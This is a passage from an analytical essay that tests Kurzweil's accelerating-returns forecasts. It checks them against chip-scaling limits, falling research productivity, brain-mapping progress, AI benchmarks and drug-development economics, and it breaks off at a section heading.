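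Tuomi's history also describes an early bottleneck that chip makers bypassed. In the mid-1960s, customers wanted hundreds of different chips in small numbers, and designing each one cost too much. Chip makers turned to calculators and memory chips, which they could sell in large numbers from a single design. Moore later wrote that the old problems "were not necessarily solved; they were simply circumvented". With the microprocessor, programmers then took over much of the design work, because they could adapt one chip to many purposes.

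### Heat and parallel chips

The next major obstacle was heat. For decades, engineers could make transistors smaller and faster without making the chip hotter, a relationship known as Dennard scaling. When a transistor's length and width shrink to 70 per cent of their previous size, twice as many transistors fit into the same area. If the voltage also drops to 70 per cent, each transistor uses half as much power while switching about 1.4 times as fast, so the chip's total power stays the same.

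This ended around 2004. Engineers could not keep lowering the voltage, because the transistors would have leaked too much current when switched off. At a fixed voltage, the same shrinkage and speed-up would have doubled the heat from each square millimetre, so clock speeds stalled.

Manufacturers bypassed the limit by putting several processors, or cores, on one chip. Programmers then had to divide their work between the cores, and under Amdahl's law the part that can't be divided limits the total speedup. Coyle and Hampton's data on integer calculations between 2005 and 2015 show this effect. The cost of running many tasks at once halved about every 2.8 years, while the cost of running a single task halved every 4.8 years.

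Graphics chips take the same idea further. Engineers designed them to draw images, which requires the same simple calculation for many points at once. Training a neural network is also mostly repeated multiplication, and from about 2010 researchers increasingly used graphics chips for it. Google later built Tensor Processing Units, chips designed specifically for the matrix arithmetic of machine learning.

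Specialised chips kept costs falling, but only for work that suits them, so their effect on computing as a whole depends on how much work people can move onto them. Coyle and Hampton tried several assumptions for 2015 to 2022. If graphics chips reached 5 per cent of use by 2022, the overall doubling time was 16 years. If they reached about 45 per cent, their share in the leading supercomputers, it was five years. On the most generous assumption, it was 3.6 years. Kurzweil's category, computing power per dollar, therefore no longer has a single growth rate. An AI laboratory has bypassed the bottleneck fairly successfully, while a firm with old sequential software has come closer to being capped by it.

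### The limits of shrinking

Kurzweil expected transistor shrinking to end by 2019. According to a 2005 review of his book on the blog Crooked Timber, transistors would be smaller than atoms within about 15 years if the trend continued, and industry plans allowed for perhaps a 100-fold increase in computing power. Engineers have since exceeded those plans. Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips hold about 100 billion transistors on each piece of silicon, compared with hundreds of millions on a typical chip in 2005.

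Shrinking has slowed, however, and names such as "2 nanometre" no longer describe any length on the chip. The main features are still tens of nanometres apart, although some layers are only a few nanometres thick. For comparison, silicon atoms are about a quarter of a nanometre apart. Part of the gain has come from new transistor shapes, first upright fins and then stacked sheets, which leak less current. The three-dimensional circuits that Kurzweil called the obvious next paradigm are used mainly in memory, where manufacturers stack hundreds of layers. Processors remain mostly flat, and carbon nanotubes have not replaced silicon. Kurzweil's general prediction that something would take over has held up better than his prediction of what it would be.

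Lower precision has brought another large gain. Computers traditionally store numbers for scientific work in 32 or 64 bits, but neural networks tolerate rounding errors, so designers moved to 16, then 8 and now sometimes 4 bits. A multiplier for shorter numbers needs far fewer transistors, and shorter numbers are quicker to move. Nvidia's H100 chip of 2022 performs about 67 trillion 32-bit calculations a second on its general-purpose circuits and almost 2,000 trillion 8-bit calculations on its specialised ones.

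But this gain comes from calculating less precisely, so it doesn't help with calculations that need many digits. Engineers have already halved the number of bits three times, from 32 to 4, and can halve it only twice more before they reach a single bit. A series of one-off gains like this can look like a steady trend as long as someone keeps finding the next one.

### The cost of factories

An economic bottleneck can stop one firm without stopping the technology. In the mid-1980s, Intel would have needed 400 million dollars for new facilities to make a new generation of memory chips. Moore recalled that the decision not to invest was very easy because nobody in the business was making money. Intel left the memory market, but competitors stayed and memory chips kept improving.

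A leading chip factory now costs about 20 billion dollars or more. The most advanced chips also require machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and the newest cost more than 350 million dollars each. Chip makers have managed these costs mostly by sharing factories. Companies such as Nvidia and Apple design chips but don't own chip factories, and specialist manufacturers, above all TSMC in Taiwan, spread the cost of a factory over many customers.

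This solution has concentrated chipmaking in fewer companies. Some twenty or more made the most advanced chips at the start of the century, but only TSMC, Samsung and Intel do now, so buyers, including those of AI chips, have few alternatives. The solution also works only while the market grows. If the next factory costs twice as much, a company has to expect enough sales to pay for it.

### More researchers for each doubling

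People had to find each of these bypasses. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured how many researchers this took. They define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. To count researchers, they divide the research spending of chip makers and their equipment suppliers by the wage of highly educated workers, so that higher salaries don't count as more research.

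Chip density grew by about 35 per cent a year from 1971 to 2014, doubling roughly every two years. Over the same period the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell to one-eighteenth of its original level, a decline of about 6.8 per cent a year. Each doubling needed about 14 per cent more researchers than the one before.

Steady growth and falling research productivity are compatible, because

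growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

If research productivity falls by 7 per cent a year while research effort rises by 7 per cent, chip density keeps growing at a roughly constant rate. A graph of chip density alone shows this steady growth but not the rising effort behind it.

These figures put φ at roughly 0.8, because research effort had to rise by about 0.2 per cent for every 1 per cent improvement in density. That is not far below the value of one in Kurzweil's model, but the difference has a large effect over forty years. Density rose more than a millionfold between 1971 and 2011, but would have risen only about 800-fold if the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level.

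Kurzweil's fuller model, in which the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to spending on computation, fits even worse. If research effort stands in for that spending, an 18-fold increase should have shortened the doubling time from two years to about six weeks. Instead, the extra money only kept the pace from falling. The feedback he describes did exist, since more people bought chips as they got cheaper and the sales paid for more research, but rising difficulty offset the gains.

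Density leaves out some of what the researchers achieved, because some of them worked on lower power use or better processor designs. Counting those achievements would make the decline smaller, but they would have to be very large to cancel a factor of 18.

Bloom and his colleagues found the same pattern outside computing. Yields of maize, soybeans, cotton and wheat in the United States roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. By one of their measures, research to improve maize and soybean seeds grew more than twentyfold between 1969 and 2009. Across the crops, research productivity fell by about 5 per cent a year, though the rate depends on the crop and on what counts as research.

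For medicine, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compares the years of life saved by lower death rates with the number of scientific publications on each disease. Between 1985 and 2006, the gain for each published clinical trial on cancer fell from more than eight years of life per 100,000 people to just over one, though it had risen in the decade before. The evidence for medicine is weaker than for chips, because new treatments can make research more productive for a while and the number of publications is a poorer measure of effort than the number of researchers.

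Chips are a favourable case compared with these fields and with the economy as a whole. Their research productivity fell quickly each year, mainly because the technology improved so fast, but each 1 per cent of improvement required less additional research than in most other industries. If even computing needed 18 times as many researchers to keep its pace, Kurzweil can't safely assume that other fields will accelerate with constant research effort.

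### How far physics allows computing to go

In 2000, Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, calculated an upper bound on the speed of any computer. Quantum mechanics limits how fast a system with energy E can change from one distinct state to another, so it can perform at most 2E/(πħ) operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. For one kilogram of matter, with all its mass counted as energy, the bound is about 5 × 10⁵⁰. An H100 board weighs roughly that much and performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is about 118 doublings below the bound. Lloyd's bound clearly isn't what limits chips today, though nobody could build a machine that reached it, which would be about as hot as a thermonuclear explosion.

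Landauer's limit is much closer. The IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 uses 700 watts, or about 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 8-bit operation at full speed, which is 120 million times the limit for one bit. But each operation erases many bits. If it erases a thousand, the chip uses about 100,000 times the minimum energy, which leaves room for around 17 doublings in energy efficiency. At one doubling every two or three years, those would take several decades.

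Those decades shrink if computing improves as fast as Kurzweil forecasts. He expects a thousand-dollar computer to make 10²⁶ calculations a second by the mid-2040s. Even if each calculation erased only one bit and the machine ran at Landauer's limit, it would need 290 kilowatts. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost more than the computer within a day and a half. He also expects the world to buy a billion such computers each year, and a single year's purchases would need about fifteen times as much power as humanity now uses for all purposes.

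Kurzweil's answer to this limit, in *The Singularity Is Near*, is reversible computing. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run each step backwards, so it doesn't have to erase bits, and Landauer's limit does not apply to those steps. The physics is sound, but nobody has yet built a reversible computer that competes with ordinary chips. The hardware Kurzweil predicts for 2045 therefore requires another change of paradigm within about twenty years, because speeding up the present trend would not be enough.

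## Brain science and the route to machine intelligence

Kurzweil's forecast needs software as well as fast hardware, and he looked to brain research for the software. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves thought the software would not be ready on his schedule. They published their objection in October 2011 and Kurzweil answered a week later, so there are now fifteen years of results to check both against.

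### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves (2011) argued that nobody can write the software for a singularity without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. Brain science would have to speed up enormously to reach that understanding by 2045, and they saw no sign that this was happening.

They called the obstacle the "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system, they typically need more specialised knowledge to describe it, and they have to keep extending their theories. Each step therefore tends to take more work than the last, much as each doubling of chip density took more researchers. Breakthroughs also come irregularly. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* gives the example of long-term potentiation (the lasting strengthening of a connection between neurons through use), whose date of discovery could not have been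 predicted from a trend.

Allen and Greaves considered two ways around the problem. The first was to copy a brain from detailed scans. They objected that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy doesn't explain how it flies, a comparison that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats. The second was to build an intelligent machine from scratch. They thought AI research was far from this goal and subject to the same brake, because its programs were brittle. A program that played excellent chess could not use that skill in any other game.

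Their article doesn't measure how fast either field was moving or how far it had to go. As AI Impacts point out, slow progress and a long way to go don't by themselves show that researchers will get there after 2045.

### Kurzweil's reply

In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen had apparently not read *The Singularity Is Near*. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reproduces his main arguments. He compares technology, with its irregular breakthroughs, to a gas, whose molecules move unpredictably although its temperature and pressure follow precise laws. The comparison works fairly well for computing power, where many competing projects add up to a trend, but less well if progress depends on one particular discovery, because then there is nothing to average.

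His more interesting argument puts a limit on how complicated the brain's design can be. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes of data, which he estimates would compress to about 50 million because so much of it repeats. The brain has something like 100 trillion connections among 86 billion neurons. To list each connection's target separately would take

10¹⁴ × log₂(8.6 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits,

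or about 450 trillion bytes. That is nine million times the size of the compressed genome, so the genome can't contain such a list. It must contain rules that cells apply over and over. Kurzweil concludes that the brain is highly repetitive, with around a billion similar pattern-recognising circuits in the cortex, and that researchers who understand one of them will understand a great deal about the rest.

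Kurzweil's estimates of the compressed genome have ranged from 12 million to 100 million bytes, including 23 million in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, but that variation is small compared with a gap of millions of times. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) raises a better objection, that a developing brain also takes in information from the body and its surroundings. Kurzweil accepts that learning adds a lot, and answers that AI systems can learn too.

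But a short recipe can still be very hard to work out. The genome specifies the order of amino acids in a protein, but how the chain folds depends on physics and chemistry that the genome doesn't spell out. The biologist PZ Myers complained in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010) that Kurzweil gave no reason for his dates except exponential growth. The genome argument doesn't justify the dates either, because it limits how much there is to discover, whereas the complexity brake concerns how long discovery takes.

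Kurzweil also said he wanted to learn how the brain's parts process information and use those methods in AI, and denied wanting to simulate a whole brain without understanding it. He remarked in passing that much of AI had advanced "without significant insight as to how the brain performs similar functions". The writer Lincoln Cannon went further in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), arguing that a singularity doesn't require understanding at all, though he had in mind machines modelled on brain scans.

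### From a worm to a cubic millimetre of mouse

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. Biologists completed the first in 1986, for a worm with 302 neurons. In 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published one for the brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 139,000 neurons. Scientific Frontline's *Complete Fruit Fly Connectome Mapped* (2026) describes a map of around 160,000 neurons that joins a fly's brain to its nerve cord, which controls the legs and wings.

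The largest complete map of neural connections so far covers the central nervous system of a male fruit fly. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published it in September, after a decade of work, in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. It contains over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain*.

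In mammals, researchers have mapped only small pieces at this level of detail. The MICrONS Consortium (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, recorded the activity of around 75,000 neurons while an awake mouse watched films. Princeton Engineering explains that the team then cut a cubic millimetre of that tissue into about 28,000 slices, photographed them with electron microscopes and used AI to trace each cell from slice to slice. Science Media Centre Spain (2025) reports that the block contains about 84,000 neurons and 524 million connections. A mouse has some 70 million neurons, so the block holds a little over a thousandth of them. A piece of human brain of about the same size contained 16,000 neurons, according to Scientific American's *Biggest Brain Map Ever Shows Mouse Neurons in Stunning Detail*.

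AI does most of the tracing, but people still have to correct its mistakes. FlyWire's researchers estimated that correcting their map of a fly brain took about 33 years of work. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would take 20 million years. Better software will surely reduce that figure, but it has to do so by a factor of many thousands before anyone can map a human brain.

The fly also offers a partial test of Kurzweil's claim about repetition. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), the preprint of the male fly study, sorts 166,691 neurons into 11,691 types, or about 14 neurons per type. That is rather little repetition on average, although parts of the visual system contain hundreds of near-identical circuits. Human brains look more repetitive. In 2023 Kimberly Siletti and colleagues sorted human brain cells by gene activity into about 3,300 groups, which implies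 an average of millions of neurons per group. But neurons with similar gene activity can have quite different connections, and Allen and Greaves were worried about the connections.

### How far a map is from an explanation

Wiring maps have already been useful. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* reports that comparing male and female flies traced their different behaviours to a small portion of their neurons. But a map gives only hints of how strongly each connection acts, and it doesn't record how a neuron responds to its inputs or how hormones and other chemical signals change its behaviour. Biologists had the worm's wiring diagram for decades but couldn't use it to predict what the worm would do.

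In 2024, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a computer model of the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, taking the connections from a wiring map. They didn't know the properties of the individual neurons and connections, so they trained the model to detect motion in films to find values that worked. The activity of the model's neurons then matched measurements from 26 earlier studies. The map alone would not have been enough for this prediction, because the researchers also had to know what the circuit was for. That is easy enough to guess for motion detection, but much harder for most of the human cortex.

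Allen and Greaves were right about the pace of brain science. In 2002 Kurzweil called it conservative to expect a detailed model of the human brain within twenty-five years, or by 2027. The neuroscientist Henry Markram's Blue Brain Project aimed to simulate a full human brain by 2023 and did not come close.

### Networks trained on data

AI advanced anyway, mainly through artificial neural networks, which consist of simple units connected by adjustable numbers called weights. To train a language model, engineers give it a passage of text and have it assign a probability to every possible next word. An algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would improve the prediction, adjusts all the weights slightly, and repeats this on the next passage. Nobody writes rules of grammar or a theory of reasoning into the program.

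Frank Rosenblatt built his Perceptron, an early neural network, in the 1950s, but limited computing power held such models back, according to The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*. By the time of the exchange with Allen in 2011, graphics chips had made much larger networks practical. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a contest to recognise objects in photographs with a network they had trained on 1.2 million images using two gaming cards. Its five best guesses missed the correct label 15 per cent of the time, against 26 per cent for the runner-up.

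Language models took the method much further. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, which its engineers set by training it on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The code that defines and trains such a network is tiny compared with the resulting weights. This supports Kurzweil's general point that a short design can produce a very complicated system, whether or not the brain works similarly.

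The units in neural networks are loosely modelled on neurons, and networks for images borrowed ideas from research on the visual cortex of cats. But these discoveries date from the 1940s to 1960s, and progress after 2012 did not require a theory of cognition. Engineers still understand only fragments of what happens inside the networks they train.

The complexity brake was thus a real constraint on one route to machine intelligence, but AI researchers took another, which was to build a machine from scratch. Allen and Greaves had listed this route, but they wrongly assumed that its builders would also need to understand intelligence first. Data and computation could largely substitute for that understanding. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* makes this point with a comparison to birds. Aircraft designers used propellers and fixed wings, so the intricacy of a bird's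 wing did not show how hard it would be to build a flying machine.

Kurzweil didn't foresee the route very well either. In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), he was unimpressed by neural networks and preferred hidden Markov models, a statistical technique he had used in his own work on speech recognition. As with chips, he correctly predicted that some method would get past the obstacle but was largely wrong about which one.

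### The forecast for 2029

Kurzweil's date for human-level AI depends on the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a controlled version of the test on modern systems with 284 participants, who were students and people recruited online. Each judge chatted by text with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. If judges couldn't tell them apart, they would pick the machine as the person half the time.

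Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when researchers had told it to act like a shy young person familiar with internet culture. Llama 3.1 reached 56 per cent with the same instructions. Without the persona, both scored below 40 per cent. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, managed 23 per cent, which suggests that the judges were not just guessing.

This wouldn't win Kurzweil his bet with Mitch Kapor. Under their rules, three judges each interview the machine and three people for two hours per interview, and the machine has to fool at least two of the judges. It must also rank at least as human as two of the three people. Two hours give the judges far more time to probe for weaknesses than five minutes would, so the bet remains open.

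Tests of professional work are better evidence of usefulness. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI collected tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal brief or planning a patient's care. Experienced professionals then compared an AI system's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best model in September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in about 48 per cent of comparisons, and in December OpenAI reported 71 per cent for its own GPT-5.2. OpenAI designed the test and sells one of the products. Each task also comes with clear instructions and the necessary files, whereas most jobs involve finding out what needs doing. Still, no such system existed in 2011, and the brittle programs Allen and Greaves described could not have attempted such a range of work.

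With three years left, the forecast for 2029 looks far more plausible than it did when they wrote. It isn't yet correct.

### Will present methods stall?

Some critics think that training on data will stall before it produces general human-level ability. A participant in *At least an equal level of data efficiency*, a 2025 exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a system able to do all human work must learn from about as little data as people do and handle situations it has never encountered. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by age 13, while Llama 3.1 trained on roughly 100,000 times as many. The opponent replies that machines could automate human work with lower data efficiency. A company pays for training once and can run any number of copies, whereas every person has to learn from the beginning.

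Whether machines can handle novelty is harder to settle. The critic cites Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on autonomous driving until 2022 and said in October 2025 that self-driving cars were still "nowhere near done". Driving is a demanding case because rare events can kill people. Results in mathematics suggest that machines can handle some new problems. A version of Google DeepMind's Gemini solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets new problems every year, and scored high enough for a gold medal. However, olympiad problems may differ from each other less than the surprises of an ordinary job do.

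Karpathy put general AI about a decade away. If he is right, Kurzweil's date of 2029 is several years too early, but general AI would still arrive before 2045, the deadline Allen and Greaves thought impossible to meet. A longer stall could make their argument relevant again. The human brain is the only known system that learns so much from so little data, and if engineers can't find another way to do it, they may have to work out how the brain does.

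## Gene sequencing and new medicines

Since 2001 the cost of reading a human genome has fallen faster than the cost of computing. But drug companies spent more and more on research for each new medicine over the second half of the twentieth century, and cheaper sequencing has done little to reverse that. Because both trends are in medical research, comparing them is a fairly direct test of how much one fast-improving tool can speed up a whole field.

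### Opposite trends in one field

Since 2001, the US National Human Genome Research Institute has published the sequencing costs of the centres it funds. Sequencing a human genome cost more than 95 million dollars in 2001 and 525 dollars in 2022, according to DataHub's *The evolution of DNA sequencing costs*, which uses the institute's figures. The cost fell about 180,000-fold, halving every fourteen months on average.

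The cost of sequencing a genome fell fastest in the four years after late 2007. Before that, the centres had refined a method from the 1970s, and the cost had halved about every twenty months, to roughly 7 million dollars. They then switched to machines that read millions of short DNA fragments at once, and the cost halved every five months, to less than 8,000 dollars. Each halving since has taken almost three years. This fits Kurzweil's view that one S-curve takes over from another. In 2001 he had used the Human Genome Project as an example, because it finished slightly early although critics had once calculated that it would take thousands of years at the speed of the time.

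Drug development shows the opposite trend. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell and three colleagues reported that the number of new drugs the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved per billion dollars of industry research, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, which is "Moore" spelled backwards.

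*Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, a later essay by Scannell for the OECD, puts the total fall in productivity at roughly a hundredfold by 2010. The FDA kept approving 20 to 30 drugs a year while research spending rose sharply. By 2010 companies were spending $2.17 billion per new drug, including the failures, according to Soft Machines' blog post *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry*. As a joke, the post extends the trend to an "anti-singularity" in 2329, when a single drug would cost more than the world's output.

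Counting approvals is a crude measure, as Scannell admits. A vaccine that ends a pandemic counts the same as a cancer drug that adds a few weeks of life, and the FDA asks for far more evidence than it did in the 1950s. But the financial returns on drug research have also fallen since about 2000, so the decline isn't just a result of how drugs are counted.

### Why new drugs became so expensive

The 2012 paper gives four explanations. One is the "better than the Beatles" problem. A new drug has to beat good older drugs that are now cheap, much as new bands would struggle to sell anything if the Beatles' records were free and nobody ever tired of them. Regulators also tend to raise their demands after each safety scandal and seldom lower them. Companies hired more people and started more projects while profits were high. They also relied too much on testing vast numbers of molecules against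 a single protein, which often fails to predict what a drug will do in a patient.

In his later essay, Scannell connects the competition from old drugs with the failure of laboratory tests. For bacterial infections and high blood pressure, researchers had animal tests that predicted human results well, so they found good drugs. When the patents expired, other firms sold copies at about a tenth of the price. These copies now make up over 90 per cent of American prescriptions, up from about a third in 1994. Treating those diseases now offers little money, so companies have moved on to diseases such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancers, where the laboratory tests are poor. Research productivity fell in drugs as it did in chips, but the expensive part of drug research is finding out which ideas for treatments work, and Scannell doesn't think such ideas have become scarce.

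The decline stopped around 2010. Scannell reports a modest recovery since then, with yearly approvals roughly doubling, and BioSpace's *Cancer, rare disease dominate FDA approvals in H1 2026* counts 26 new drugs in the first half of 2026. Part of the recovery comes from drugs for rare diseases, which have fewer potential patients. Deloitte's *Measuring the return from pharmaceutical innovation* (2026) estimates that the expected return on research at twenty large companies also rose, from 1.2 per cent in 2022 to 7.0 per cent in 2025. Without the new obesity and diabetes drugs, the 2025 figure would be 2.9 per cent.

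Costs are still rising, too. Deloitte's estimate of the average cost per drug reached $2.67 billion in 2025, according to Cambridge Network's *Weight loss drugs boom drives pharma R&D returns*. Other estimates differ widely. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites a median of just under $1 billion for 63 drugs, mostly from small and mid-sized companies, and a mean of about $2.8 billion for drugs from ten large companies.

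### What cheap sequencing did and didn't change

Sequencing everyone in a trial of 1,000 patients would have cost 95 billion dollars in 2001. At 525 dollars per patient, it costs about half a million dollars, a small part of a trial budget of tens or hundreds of millions. The early part of that fall in price made new kinds of research possible, but any further fall can save such a trial at most half a million dollars.

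Gene sequencing helped most with rare diseases. Many of them come from a fault in a single gene, which sequencing can find. Researchers can then identify the patients who have the fault and reproduce it in cells or animals to test medicines, and these tests predict human results fairly well. Common diseases usually depend on many genes, each with a small effect, and on how people live. A company can't tell from a list of those genes which protein to block, or whether blocking it will help.

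A numerical example shows why the quality of the laboratory test matters so much. Suppose one in 100 candidate drugs works in people, and the test passes 90 per cent of the good ones but also 10 per cent of the bad ones. Of 100 candidates, it passes on average 0.9 good ones and 9.9 bad ones, so about 8 per cent of the drugs that reach human trials will work. If cheaper tools let a company test 1,000 candidates, ten times as many drugs reach trials, but still only 8 per cent of them work, and each success costs as much in trials as before. If a better test passes only 2 per cent of the bad candidates and still 90 per cent of the good ones, the share that works rises to 31 per cent.

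### From discovery to approval

Drug candidates have to get through several stages, and most fail. The table combines the FDA's typical trial sizes and lengths, as given in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), with success rates that the industry association BIO calculated for 2011 to 2020.

| Stage | What happens | Typical length | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and animal tests | Researchers choose a target in the body, find a molecule that acts on it and check its safety in animals | roughly 3 to 6 years | few |
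| Phase I | 20 to 100 people take it, to find a safe dose | several months | 52% |
| Phase II | Up to several hundred patients take it, to see whether it seems to work | several months to 2 years | 29% |
| Phase III | 300 to 3,000 patients take part in a comparison with a placebo or existing treatment | 1 to 4 years | 58% |
| Review | The regulator examines the evidence | about 6 to 12 months | 91% |

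Multiplied together, these rates mean that about 8 per cent of drugs entering Phase I reach the market. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, a 2026 review, puts the share at about 10 per cent and attributes around three-quarters of development costs to failures.

The three phases add up to less than seven years, but clinical development as a whole took a median of ten years in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026). The median was 8.9 years in 2024 (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). IQVIA, a company that runs trials and sells health data, blames slow recruitment of patients, longer trials and the gaps between trials. Companies use those gaps to analyse results, raise money and negotiate the next trial, so better organisation could shorten them.

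If discovery takes three years out of ten and AI makes it instantaneous, the other seven years remain, so by Amdahl's law the whole process becomes only 10/7, or about 1.4, times faster. If the three years of discovery come before clinical development, and we use IQVIA's figure of ten years for that stage, the process becomes only 1.3 times faster.

Costs respond more to the success rate. Take a candidate that costs 30 million dollars to discover and test in animals, then 15 million in Phase I, 40 million in Phase II and 200 million in Phase III. Round the success rates to 50, 30 and 60 per cent for the three phases and 90 per cent for the review. Half the candidates reach Phase II and 15 per cent reach Phase III, so the average spending per candidate is

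30 + 15 + 0.5 × 40 + 0.15 × 200 = 95 million dollars.

Only 8.1 per cent of drug candidates win approval, so at $95 million per candidate, each approved drug costs about $1.17 billion. These costs are illustrative and exclude interest on the money tied up during development.

| Change | Cost per approved drug (million dollars) |
|---|---|
| None | 1,170 |
| Discovery costs half as much | 990 |
| Discovery costs nothing | 800 |
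| Phase II success doubles to 60% | 770 |
| Discovery costs nothing and Phase II success doubles | 590 |

Faster discovery saves money only if it also takes less work. Even free discovery would save slightly less than doubling the success rate of one phase would. A company with a fixed budget could then develop about 50 per cent more drugs, but each would take as long as before.

### AI in drug research by late 2026

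AI's clearest scientific success has been predicting the shapes of proteins. Chemists who know a protein's shape can look for molecules that fit it, but finding the shape by experiment could take months or years. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on roughly 170,000 known structures, and in 2020 it predicted many shapes about as accurately as experiments did. Like language models, it relied on data instead of a complete theory. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

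Scannell accepts that this is real progress, but argues that AI has advanced most in areas that rarely hold up drug research. Chemistry had already become much easier between 1950 and 2010, yet the cost of a new drug rose.

The trial results so far are mixed. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule for rentosertib, a drug against a fatal scarring of the lungs. According to *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026), the company took 18 months to get from a target to a candidate drug, where traditional methods would need three to four years. Saving about two years would make a thirteen-year process roughly 1.2 times faster. In a Phase II trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more after twelve weeks, while those on a placebo lost about 20. But only 18 people took that dose, so a larger trial could easily give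 a different result.

In September 2026 Chinese regulators gave conditional approval to Mprosevir, a pill for mild and moderate COVID-19. Global Times' *China's first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing* describes how its developers searched a library of 49 billion compounds. A chemical method that labels each compound with a strand of DNA reduced these to just over 100, and an AI model then picked nine within days. Six of the nine worked well in laboratory tests. The developers took three and a half years from finding the candidate to finishing the trials, which is very fast, though COVID-19 suits fast trials because patients are plentiful and either recover or get worse within weeks.

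No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug on which the FDA is due to decide in early 2027. Whether zasocitinib counts as AI-discovered is disputed, because the company Nimbus discovered it using both machine learning and physics-based simulation. Other AI candidates have failed in Phase I or Phase II trials.

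Success rates may be starting to improve. IQVIA (2026) found that 75 per cent of AI-enabled drugs at small companies passed Phase I in the latest three-year period, although rates across the industry held steady. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a Phase II success rate of 45 per cent at companies built around AI, against 29 per cent for the industry. In the cost example, raising Phase II success from 30 to 45 per cent would cut the cost of a new drug by almost a quarter. That would matter more than anything AI has done to speed up discovery. However, there are few such drugs so far, and their developers may have chosen well-understood targets, where any method succeeds more often.

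### Amodei's "compressed 21st century"

Current AI systems mostly help with particular steps. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei asks what would happen if AI could do all the intellectual work of biology. He used to work in biology and neuroscience and now heads the AI company Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. He imagines millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and able to work ten to a hundred times faster than a person. It has no body, but it can direct laboratory robots and human staff.

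Much of the essay is a version of the bottleneck argument. Amodei asks what becomes scarce when intelligence is plentiful, and lists five things.

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells grow and animals age no faster for a clever experimenter, and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
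- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and the need for consent.
- Physical laws set absolute limits.

He therefore rejects a singularity that transforms the world in days. But he forecasts that such AI would bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years, including cures for most cancers and perhaps a doubled human lifespan.

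He bases this on his estimate that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks more talent could raise the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries also could have come earlier. Biologists knew in the 1980s about the bacterial DNA sequences behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to turn them into a gene-editing tool. Successful projects often started small, so lack of money did not hold them back. Many were also independent of each other, so AI systems could pursue them at the same time.

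Amodei makes a reasonable case that ingenuity is scarce in biology, but his factor of ten is a guess, as he says himself. The CRISPR example is also weaker than it looks. For much of those 25 years, biologists were still sequencing the genomes and doing the experiments that revealed what the bacterial system did, so a smarter scientist in 1990 would have had fewer clues to work with.

Amodei is open to AI producing a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of a hundred years in one, because experiments would still take time to run and some would go wrong the first time. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that he gives no reason for AI to stay near the level of the best humans throughout that period. Amodei argues that even smarter systems would run into the same limits, so extra intelligence would add less and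 less.

### Can intelligence get around the trials?

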